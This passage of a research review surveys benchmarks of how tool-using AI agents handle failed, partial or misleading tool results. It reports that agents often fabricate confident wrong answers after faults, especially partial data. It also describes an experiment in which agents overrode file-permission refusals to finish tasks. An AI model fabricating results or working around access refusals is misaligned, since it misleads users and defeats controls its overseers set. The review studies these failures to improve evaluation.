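Stopping helps the user only if the model then describes what happened. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined agents' final answers after a fault. Its test, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks and eight tools that work on real files, small databases and a local web server. When an agent tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system itself blocks it. Every task has a known correct answer and was designed so that the agent could reach it another way.

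The nine types of fault include timeouts, locked databases, missing files and partial results, where the tool returns only some of the data without an error. Temporary faults disappear on a retry half the time, and the others persist. Kaynar and colleagues ran four models three times on each compatible combination of task and fault, for 2,100 disrupted runs in total.

They first had language models sort the runs by type of behavior, such as a retry loop or a drift away from the question. Two judges agreed on only 67% of a sample of 216 runs. Kaynar and colleagues therefore compared each final answer with the known correct one and used just three labels:

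- Correct: the agent gives the right result, including one it reached by a workaround.
- Fabricated: the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported value.
- Honest failure: the agent reports that the data is unavailable, states no result, or gives no answer.

With these labels, the same two judges agreed on 94% of the runs. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels behind the published results:

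| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but their failures affected users very differently. About half of Claude Haiku's failures were confident wrong answers, compared with one in six of DeepSeek's. Counting only correct answers would put the two models within five points of each other.

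Both failure labels, "fabrication" and "honest", cover more than their names suggest. In one run labelled a fabrication, the agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 when the answer was 48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received, but the tool had returned only half of them. The agent failed to notice the missing data, which few people would call inventing an answer. An ordinary arithmetic mistake would also count as fabrication, and an agent that ran out of steps without answering would count as honest. Kaynar and colleagues also ran each model 90 times without faults but don't report how often those runs gave wrong answers, so it is unclear how many of the fabrications the faults caused.

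### Partial data and outright refusals

The type of fault had a large effect on whether an agent failed honestly:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

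Agents almost never got past a refused permission, but they usually admitted it. Partial results led to more than twice as many fabrications as any other fault. The true figure for partial results is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault it changed nothing, for example when the tool had returned a single row and there was nothing to cut.

These faults differ in many ways, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a comparison on 27 tasks that kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a statement that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the statement. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated often in both cases, at 37% and 33%.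 The returned content therefore affects fabrication on its own, at least for the stronger models.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behavior silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. They support this with the finding that agents who retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those who retried once or not at all. This comparison is weak evidence because partial results never visibly fail, so all runs with them fall into the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate. Among runs with refused permissions or logins, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

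Kaynar and colleagues found stronger evidence when they instructed the agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication after a refused permission fell from 15% to 6%, but fabrication after partial results was essentially unchanged, at 38% before and 40% after. An agent that doesn't detect that its data is incomplete can follow the instruction and still give a false answer. Detecting a fault and reporting it truthfully are therefore separate abilities, and a test needs both kinds of fault to measure them.

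Reasoning before each action seems to help agents notice faults. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that step, the share of correct answers stayed at about 45%, but the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% when tools returned partial results. Their remedy was a stronger model that monitors the agent and uses ordinary code to check its answer against the tool results. This cut the fabrication rate to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% with partial results.

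Some recoveries may be undesirable. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, which they normally prevented. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a refused permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as successful recovery, but in a company's file system a refusal may be deliberate, and an agent that overrides it could do more harm than one that gives up. A tester should decide beforehand which refusals the agent may work around and state this in the task.

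### True results that look wrong

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting a correct tool result. ToolFailBench, which Soni designed to separate skipped calls from ignored results, tests for this without making any tool fail. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the model needs a tool that returns a value chosen to contradict one the model probably learned in training, such as a share price. The model passes if it calls the tool and uses the returned value in its answer. The other 250 tasks need no tool.

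A rule-based program and two language models label each run, and the majority decides. The results for five of the 19 models on the tasks that need a tool were:

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
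| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored the tool's result in more than 5.5% of these tasks. In most failures, the model answered from memory without calling the tool. The Llama models also called a tool in most of the tasks that didn't need one (78% for the larger model and 98% for the smaller).

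Models ignored tool results more often in some fields than in others. According to the rule-based labels alone, the median rate among the other 17 models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that prices and company valuations that models remember may interfere with their use of the returned values. The rule-based program can also mistake a faithful paraphrase for an ignored result, so the finance figure may be somewhat too high.

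ToolFailBench rewards a model for trusting a surprising result, whereas ToolMaze's implicit faults reward it for doubting one. A model that accepted every result would never ignore one in ToolFailBench, but it would miss every implicit fault in ToolMaze. The metro trip shows why a tester needs both. A duration of 2 minutes is impossible, but 41 minutes could be correct if engineers have closed part of the line. A good model should question the 2-minute result and report the 41-minute one, even if it remembers the trip taking 22 minutes.

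Other fields, such as medical screening, handle this with two rates. Here, the hit rate would be the share of false results that the model questions, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of true results that it rejects. A warning like the one in ToolMaze may well raise both. The two benchmarks can't simply be combined to measure these rates, because they use different tasks and prompts. ToolFailBench also forbids further calls after the result arrives, so a model that reasonably doubts a surprising result, such as a laboratory value, can't check it again. A better test would include both false values and true but surprising ones in the same tasks, and allow a second call.

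Model developers also treat misreported tool results as a separate topic. Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a report on a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on misrepresenting tool results. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for several deceptive behaviors, including using a calculator tool to avoid citations. A rate from ordinary use would not be directly comparable with Kaynar and colleagues' figures, because it depends on how often the tools failed and whether anyone knew the correct answer.

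### When repeating a call is safe but not enough

The right response to a timeout is less obvious when the tool call changes something. Suppose the agent sends Ana a message and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. If the agent sends the message again, she may get it twice, and if it assumes the first attempt worked, she may never get it. If it stops, neither the agent nor the user knows whether she got the message.

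Engineers often make such calls idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. They commonly give each action a fixed identifier so that the receiving service can recognize and ignore a repeat. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested whether this is enough. Xu collected 96 responses from two models, each proposing an action such as updating a support ticket. Xu then replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's calls, while injecting crashes, lost responses and other faults. A separate record at the receiving end showed what had happened.

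The full version keeps a log of intended and completed actions, uses fixed identifiers, and asks the receiving service after a crash whether the action took effect. Xu calls this last step reconciliation. Three simpler versions lack the log of actions, the protection against repeats and the reconciliation. The results were the same on Windows and Linux:

| Version | Repeated effects after crashes or duplicate delivery | Outcome unclear after a crash that followed the action |
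|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but after every crash of this kind it couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. The simpler versions left fewer cases unclear, probably because resending a call and getting a confirmation settles the question, but creates a duplicate.

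In a later round with lost or delayed responses, each simpler version repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. Retries by the simpler versions duplicated every new alert and ticket update, but never a change of case status, because the receiving service first checked the current status and rejected the second attempt.

The result of 100 out of 100 follows largely from the design, since Xu had removed the step that resolves such cases. It shows that preventing duplicates is separate from learning the outcome, but not how often the problem arises in practice. The 7,513 trials on each system reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are far from independent. No model had to read an error message or decide whether to retry, so the study shows what the surrounding software can guarantee, but not what a model would do without it.

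These guarantees reduced throughput, with the full version handling about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence, so when Xu caused writes of that evidence to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

Xu's distinction shows a gap in the tests of models. ToolMaze and Lewandowska's benchmark return an error instead of executing the call, so the action never takes place and a retry can't duplicate it. In ToolMaze, 123 of the 270 tools have side effects, such as sending an email or booking a flight. A model that retries every timeout without checking whether the first call went through would look reliable in both tests but might book two seats in a real system.

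A tester could close this gap by executing some calls but withholding the results from the agent. The score would depend on how many messages Ana received, whether the agent checked the sent folder before trying again, and whether its final report was true. If the agent has no tool for checking, it can only truthfully report that the message may or may not have been sent.

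## Whether success under normal conditions predicts success under disruption

Developers often choose a model by its success rate in the clean setting, because most benchmarks publish only that. Several studies conclude that clean scores don't predict how a model copes with disruption. This conclusion can mean three different things:

- Clean success overstates the level of reliability. A model that completes 98% of tasks in the clean setting may complete far fewer when tools fail or requests are confusing.
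- Clean success puts models in the wrong order. The best model in the clean setting may not be the best one under disruption.
- Clean success hides where models fail. Two models with the same score may have different weaknesses.

Any of these can hold without the others. If disruption lowered every model's score by 25 points, clean scores would badly overstate reliability but still identify the best model. A developer deciding whether to deploy an agent at all needs to know how well it performs under disruption, while one choosing between two models needs to know which performs better.

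### How far success rates fall

Success rates fell under disruption in every study that compared them with rates under normal conditions. In ToolRobustBench, the seven models' average success fell from 0.979 without perturbation to 0.71 with it. Zheng and colleagues also combined perturbations in pairs, such as a contradictory request followed by a tool result with rival candidates. At the heavy level, average success was 0.200 with both perturbations and 0.292 with only the more harmful of the two. So a test that introduces one perturbation at a time can also overstate reliability.

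*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with ten types of disruption drawn from logs of conversations between users and agents. Five affect the user's messages, such as contradictory instructions, and five affect the tools, such as failed calls or missing data. A language model wrote the disrupted messages and tool results. Wang and colleagues tuned its instructions to reduce the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, and used the same instructions for every model tested.

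*AgentNoiseBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that success under disruption fell by an average of 20.8% of its clean value. It fell by 24.1% on VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services such as deliveries, 21.2% on τ²-bench, and 16.8% on search questions. On τ²-bench, average success was 0.64 in the clean setting, 0.56 with disturbed user messages, and 0.42 with disturbed tools.

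In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) report the largest drop. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its MCP servers and can alter, delay or withhold tool results. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. About 91% of the faults in the resulting mix are permanent, and 71% are explicit errors.

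The study gave 25 tasks to two models in three agent stacks (the software that runs the model and handles its calls). Each combination of task, model and stack ran three times without the fault injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs. A language-model judge scored task completion out of 10, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 with faults.

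Depending on the model and stack, agents finished 95 to 100% of the runs that had no faults and 88 to 97% of the runs that did, so a tester who only counted finished runs would have missed most of the damage. Some high scores were also misleading. One agent scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task even though it did a set of unit conversions from memory instead of using the tools it was supposed to use.

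None of these figures predicts how much reliability a deployed system would lose, because the testers chose how frequent and severe the disruptions were. Iannillo and colleagues matched the types of faults to public reports, but did not match the rate at which calls fail in production, and they note that such reports over-represent persistent problems. There is strong evidence that scores under normal conditions overstate reliability under disruption, but the size of the gap depends on the disruption.

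### The order of seven models in ToolRobustBench

Zheng and colleagues write that clean performance doesn't predict behavior under perturbation. Their table supports this for the level of success but much less for the order of the models:

| Model | Clean success | Clean rank | Perturbed success | Perturbed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.766 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.000 | 2 | 0.749 | 2 |
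| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.984 | 4 | 0.712 | 3 |
| Qwen Plus | 1.000 | 2 | 0.706 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.979 | 5 | 0.692 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.927 | 7 | 0.669 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.964 | 6 | 0.664 | 7 |

Three models tie at 1.000 and share the first three places, so each gets the average rank of 2. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. If $r_i$ is a model's clean rank and $q_i$ its perturbed rank, both of which average 4, the correlation is

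$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - 4)(q_i - 4)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - 4)^2 \cdot \sum_i (q_i - 4)^2}} = \frac{23}{\sqrt{26 \times 28}} \approx 0.85.$$

The two orders are therefore much alike, though seven models are too few to establish this firmly. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. The clean ranks are also based on very few failures. In 192 clean runs each, three models never failed, and the other four failed 3, 4, 7 and 14 times.

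DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for the 14, and 12 of them come from its weak baseline for altered tool results (0.750). That one set of runs puts it last in the clean ranking. Without the altered tool results and their baseline, it ties with GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.986 in the clean setting, and the correlation across all seven models rises to 0.95. The correlation falls short of 1 only because of ties, since no model that is ahead of another in the clean setting falls behind it under perturbation.

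### Reversals among the leading models

AgentNoiseBench has a larger sample and clean scores well below the maximum. Its table has 25 entries, with some models listed both with and without extended reasoning. On τ²-bench, the rank correlation between clean scores and scores with disturbed tools is about 0.89. Even so, Qwen3-Max with reasoning loses its lead, falling from 0.87 in the clean setting to 0.56 with disturbed tools, behind GPT-5.2 at 0.61. The model o3 rises from a tie for eighth place to a tie for second, although Wang and colleagues had tuned the disruptions against it.

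*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long tasks across several applications. Each model attempted every task once without changes and once with each of twelve perturbations. Each perturbation removes information, adds irrelevant information or inserts errors in one of four places: the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions.

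On Toolathlon, models rank almost the same in the clean and perturbed settings, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. On APEX-Agents, the correlation is only 0.65, mainly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from first place with a score of 88.0 to seventh with 47.0. Without this model, the correlation would be 0.88. Xu and colleagues looked for all the cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in the clean setting and failed under perturbation, and found only ten on APEX-Agents. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of 41 points across 300 runs, unless most of the loss came from partial credit.

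Xu and colleagues emphasize how much of its score a model loses under perturbation rather than the score it has left. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents in the clean setting but fell to 54.1 and 36.4 under perturbation, a difference that their clean scores could not predict. Clean scores can still predict how models rank under perturbation, even if they are poor predictors of how much each model loses. A model that can't do a task in the clean setting will rarely do it under disruption, so the two scores would be correlated even if the share each model lost were random. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% of its APEX-Agents score, the smallest share of any model, but seven other models scored higher than its 39.0 under perturbation.

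The clearest reversal is in ToolMaze, the benchmark with faults at fixed points. Four of its models compare as follows, with each fault column averaging the four kinds of fault:

| Model | Clean | Faults, standard prompt | Faults, failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

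With the standard prompt, the models' ranking under faults is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking in the clean setting. The last three models in the clean ranking are too close for their order to mean much, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 7 points in the clean setting and trails it by 9 under faults. About half of that 9-point gap comes from explicit transient faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of its runs with these faults, 19 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

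When the prompt warns of possible failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regains a slight lead, though the difference could be due to chance. The reversal therefore seems to reflect the models' default behavior. A developer who plans to include such a warning should compare models with it in the prompt.

*StressWeb* (2026) also reports that, for agents that operate websites, model rankings under normal conditions don't always hold under disruption, because some strong models' performance drops more than others'. Together, these results suggest that scores under normal conditions usually separate strong models from weak ones but are much less dependable for choosing among the top few.

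### Weaknesses a clean score can't show

When a model does well under normal conditions, evaluators have few failures to learn from. ToolRobustBench recorded 28 failures in 1,344 clean (undisrupted) runs and 4,306 in 14,112 perturbed runs. Qwen Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had perfect clean scores, and they scored almost equally well with altered tool descriptions, at 0.931 and 0.968 respectively. With altered tool results, their scores fell to 0.380 and 0.568.

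Even a model's score under one kind of disruption may be a poor predictor of its score under another. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between success with altered tool descriptions and success with altered tool results is exactly 0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked second with altered descriptions and last with altered results, though its weak baseline probably exaggerates the contrast.

The most damaging type of disruption also depends on the tasks. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, changes to written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's message did the most on Toolathlon. A model's rank by how much performance it lost on one benchmark was also almost unrelated to its rank on the other, so developers can't assume that a model that holds up well in one setting will do so in another.

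Some of the harm from disruption is higher token costs, which the success rate doesn't measure. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded under perturbation, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded in the clean setting. The median barely changed, so a few runs with very high token use caused the increase.

### Whether larger models cope better

Zhu and colleagues argue that robustness does not simply come with general ability, so developers cannot just wait for better models. They fitted a straight line to the results of six open models in ToolMaze against the logarithm of model size. For every tenfold increase in size, success under normal conditions rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88. From the ratio of these increases, they conclude that fault tolerance grows 3.66 times more slowly than basic task completion.

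The six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. Two of them are Qwen models of the same generation, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Their clean success with the standard prompt is almost the same, at 41.5% for the smaller model and 42.0% for the larger. The larger model's recovery rate for explicit permanent faults is modestly higher, at 28.4% compared with 22.9%. The slopes therefore probably reflect differences between developers as well as the effect of size.

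Iannillo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They measured the share of its fault-free score that each model kept when tools failed, and found no detectable difference. The larger model's estimated advantage was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37.

On average, models kept about 40% of their fault-free score when faults were introduced. The interval for the effect of model size is wide enough to include a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. The paper's subtitle, *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, sounds firmer than this, although Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge in the text that they can't exclude a modest effect in either direction.

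The tasks may also have been too easy for model size to matter. Among completed runs without faults, the larger model scored 8.37 and the smaller one 8.13 when the injector was present but inactive, while the smaller model scored slightly higher when the injector was absent. The test can't show whether a larger model's advantage persists under disruption if there is no clear advantage under normal conditions.

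The larger model also met more faults per run, 4.6 compared with 3.9. It finished 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, but scored higher when it finished. Nearly all the unfinished runs had hit the time limit, which is more likely with a slower model.

Comparing two sizes of one model family limits other differences, because the models probably share much of their training. But two sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend, and the results may not hold for other families. Iannillo and colleagues suspect that the agent stack matters more than the model's size, because some stacks pass errors on in a more usable form. They call this evidence suggestive, since the stacks also encountered very different numbers of faults.

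Weak evidence suggests that more capable models lose less performance under disruption. Xu and colleagues compared each model's losses with its score on an index of general capability. The three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much as the others. With ten models, however, the association between capability and loss was not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its APEX-Agents score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although they were one point apart on the index.

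Wang and colleagues claim that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models with extended reasoning are less robust in most scenarios. Their τ²-bench results point the other way. Of the eight models tested both with and without reasoning, six kept a larger share of their score with reasoning when the tools were disturbed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. The results on the search questions fit the claim better, as the reasoning group kept a slightly smaller share of its score.

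None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unclear whether the newest models have narrowed the gap between success under normal conditions and success under disruption.

### What would settle the question

To find out whether clean scores rank models in the wrong order for perturbed conditions, testers would need more models, and harder tasks so that clean scores don't bunch near the top. If the true correlation between clean and perturbed rankings were 0.85, testing thirty models instead of seven would narrow the confidence interval to roughly 0.7 to 0.93. Testers should also run the clean setting twice and compare the two rankings. If those correlated at only 0.9, a correlation of 0.85 with the perturbed ranking would be little evidence of misordering, because chance alone would explain most of the disagreement.

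Measuring the effect of model size requires a different experiment, with four or more sizes from each of several model families, similar training within each family, and tasks on which larger models clearly do better without faults. Faults should also occur at the same points for every model, as in ToolMaze.

Developers want to know how often an agent will fail once people depend on it. To learn whether scores under normal conditions or scores under disruption better predict those failures, researchers would have to test a group of agents in both settings before deployment and then record their failures in use. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison.

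## Whether comparison with one correct path distorts the score

A reference path makes a run of several calls easy to score, because a program can compare each call with its counterpart in the path. The program labels every model by the same rule, without a judge.

Comparison with one correct path can penalize a model more than once for the same mistake. Suppose a model asks for the bus instead of the metro, receives a duration of 35 minutes, and copies it correctly into the calendar. The calendar entry in the reference path is 22 minutes, so the scorer marks the calendar call as wrong too, although the model made no new mistake. Unlike the argument from many valid paths, this objection applies even if only one path is valid.

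Defenders of the reference path have good reason to count the run as a failure, since the calendar entry is wrong and the user doesn't care which step caused the error. But that doesn't justify using the share of matching calls to measure how well the model works after a mistake.

### A corrected history and the model's own

In August 2026, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues tested this directly in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. They gave five open models chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool takes a whole number, applies a formula with hidden constants, and returns another number. The model should copy that number into its next call, choosing the first tool listed if the number is even and a different one if it is odd. A call is correct if both the tool and the number are right.

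Each task runs in two arms. In the first, the testers replace the history before every step with the correct one, so a mistake at step two can't affect step three. (Papers call this teacher forcing.) In the second, the model continues from its own calls and their results, right or wrong. If $p$ is the share of correct calls with the corrected history and $g$ the share with the model's own, the loss is

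$$L = 1 - \frac{g}{p}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, had these results:

| Calls in the chain | Corrected history ($p$) | Own history ($g$) | Loss ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

For six calls, $g/p$ is 0.179/0.572, or about 0.31, so the loss is about 0.69. With a single call there is no history to correct, so both arms use the same prompt and the loss has to be 0. This makes the single-call case a useful check on the software.

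The two arms separate two effects that a single success rate would mix. The gentle fall in $p$ shows that the model gets somewhat worse as the history grows, even without mistakes in it. The much steeper fall in $g$ comes from the model's earlier errors. Noorain and colleagues conclude that the model's own mistakes reduce its ability by roughly 70% by the sixth call, but they also show that the scoring rule largely determines this figure.

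### Why no model could return to the path

In a toy example, a tool computes $3x + 1$, and the model can't see the formula. On the reference path, the model enters 5 and gets 16, and the next call has to contain 16. A model that mistakenly enters 6 gets 19 and copies it into the next call, and the scorer marks that call as wrong.

The model never received the 16 and can't work it out, because countless formulas turn 6 into 19. Each later tool in the chain then returns another number that isn't on the reference path. The mistake also changes which tool should come next, since 16 is even and 19 is odd.

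In the real tasks, the first mistake was choosing the wrong tool rather than miscopying a number. All 389 errors the models made with an error-free history were of this kind. The consequence is the same, because the wrong tool also returns a number that isn't on the correct path.

The models made 869 calls after an earlier error, and exact matching scored none of them as correct. Another call followed in 580 cases, and none of those calls returned to the correct path. The expected number of returns by chance was 0.0058. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have produced the same record as one that never did, so these zeros don't show whether the models can recover.

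This impossibility seems to come from hidden values combined with a rule that gives no credit for going back. In an ordinary application, an agent that noticed its mistake could call the tool again with 5 and receive 16. The chains in this test apparently don't allow that, because each step has one expected call and a repeated call would not match it.

### Estimates of a quantity that cannot vary

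Noorain and colleagues also tried to estimate how much an earlier error harms later calls. They define severity as

$$\pi = 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{after an error})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{no earlier error})}.$$

A severity of 0 would mean that earlier errors do no harm, and a severity of 1 would mean that no later call is correct. Under exact matching, the numerator is 0, so the severity is 1 whatever the model does.

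They then fitted a statistical model that treated severity and two recovery rates as unknown. It returned severities of 0.92 and 0.73, with 89% intervals of 0.84 to 0.99 and 0.64 to 0.83. The language model with a severity of 0.73 had not made a single matching call, but a developer would read that figure as evidence that it keeps about a quarter of its accuracy after an error. The usual diagnostics did not reveal the problem because they check whether the computation has explored the possible values properly, not whether the data can distinguish between them.

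The loss $L$ needs no fitted model, but it has a related weakness. Suppose that each of six calls has the same chance $p$ of being correct as long as all earlier ones were, and that nothing after the first error can score. The expected share of correct calls is then

$$g = \frac{p + p^2 + \dots + p^6}{6}.$$

For $p = 0.572$ this gives 0.215, and so a loss of 0.62, compared with a measured loss of 0.686 (interval 0.607 to 0.766). For the other small model, allam-2-7b, $p$ was 0.475, and the same calculation gives a loss of 0.686, compared with a measured 0.684. The match is only approximate because accuracy varies between steps, but most of the loss follows from $p$ and the scoring rule. The loss therefore adds little information about how the models behave once something has gone wrong.

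The loss also depends on where in the chain a model errs, because a mistake in the last call cannot affect any later call. The larger Llama-3.3-70B made seven errors in its four-call chains, six of them in the last call, and showed almost no loss. In six-call chains, its loss was 0.19. A tester who had stopped at four calls might have concluded that the model's mistakes do not affect its later calls.

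### Scoring each call by the value the model holds

As a remedy, Noorain and colleagues propose checking whether each call continues correctly from the number the model has. In the toy example, the first call is still wrong, because the model entered 6. The second call is correct if the model copies 19 and picks the tool for odd numbers. They had already judged the choice of tool this way and now judged the number the same way. Since they had saved every response, they could rescore the old runs without calling a model again.

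For calls with no earlier error the two rules should agree, and they did, at 65.8% correct under both. For calls after an error, severity was no longer stuck at 1:

| Model | Severity, exact matching | Severity, by the value held | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.149 | 0.021 to 0.268 |
| allam-2-7b | 1 | 0.316 | 0.066 to 0.503 |

In relative terms, Llama-3.1-8B was about 15% less accurate after an error than before one, and allam-2-7b about 32% less. Most of the apparent collapse came from values that the models could no longer reach. Neither interval includes 0, so some of the deterioration seems real, though the errors may not have caused all of it. Calls after an error come later in the run on average, when the history is longer, and $p$ falls with length even without mistakes.

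An earlier experiment separates these two causes more cleanly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum, adding a number from a given list at each turn. They too counted an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. They then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100, so length was the same in every condition.

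Large models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, and got worse as the share of false answers rose. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was false. The task involves no tool calls, so the result may not fully apply to tool use. But it supports the view that errors in the history can cause new errors, and suggests that the severity of this effect in two small models is a poor predictor of its severity in current reasoning models.

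When each call is scored by the value the model holds, the right answer is not fixed in advance, so the scorer has to work out the correct continuation for every run. That takes more programming and makes results harder to compare between systems. A model can also score highly and still fail. If it gets the first of six calls wrong and continues correctly from there, it scores five out of six, but its final number is wrong. Noorain and colleagues therefore report both scores and keep exact matching as the main one.

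The new estimates also cover only severity. If a model notices that the 19 is wrong and repeats the first call, it isn't continuing from the value it holds, so a strict version of the new rule could penalize the recovery that exact matching fails to show. To measure recovery, a tester has to let the model repeat calls and credit it for repairing the damage.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found another way to separate a first error from its consequences. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The model has to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one error can spoil the inputs of more than a hundred later calls. Pai and Xian inserted the model's first error into a correct run of the algorithm and computed the resulting fingerprint. If it matches the model's answer,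 the model made no further error that affected the result. The method requires tools that the tester can rerun exactly, and it works only for runs that produce an answer. With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those were correct.

### Two weak models and an artificial task

Almost all the evidence for the zeros comes from two models. Of the 869 calls after an error, Llama-3.1-8B made 510, allam-2-7b made 335, and two larger models made the other 24. The fifth model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 calls with its own history, so its severity can't be measured.

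Of the two small models, Llama-3.1-8B followed the basic even-and-odd rule only weakly, and allam-2-7b tended to do the opposite. The accuracy of allam-2-7b therefore depends heavily on whether the numbers it holds are even or odd, which could distort a comparison between calls before and after an error.

That matters a great deal for the estimates of 0.149 and 0.316, but less for the reasoning about scoring, which is a matter of logic and would hold for any model in this test. The model also only has to copy a number from the previous turn to get a tool argument right here, which is far easier than turning a duration into an end time. Noorain and colleagues planned a version with arguments that the model has to transform, but didn't run it.

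They claim that the result applies generally to scoring by exact match, but leave open whether it holds beyond tasks with hidden constants. The second statement is safer, because in realistic tasks the intended value is often available from another source. If the user mentioned that the metro takes 22 minutes, a model that first looked up the bus could still enter the right duration, and its call would match the reference again.

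### Wrong and missing values in FuncBenchGen

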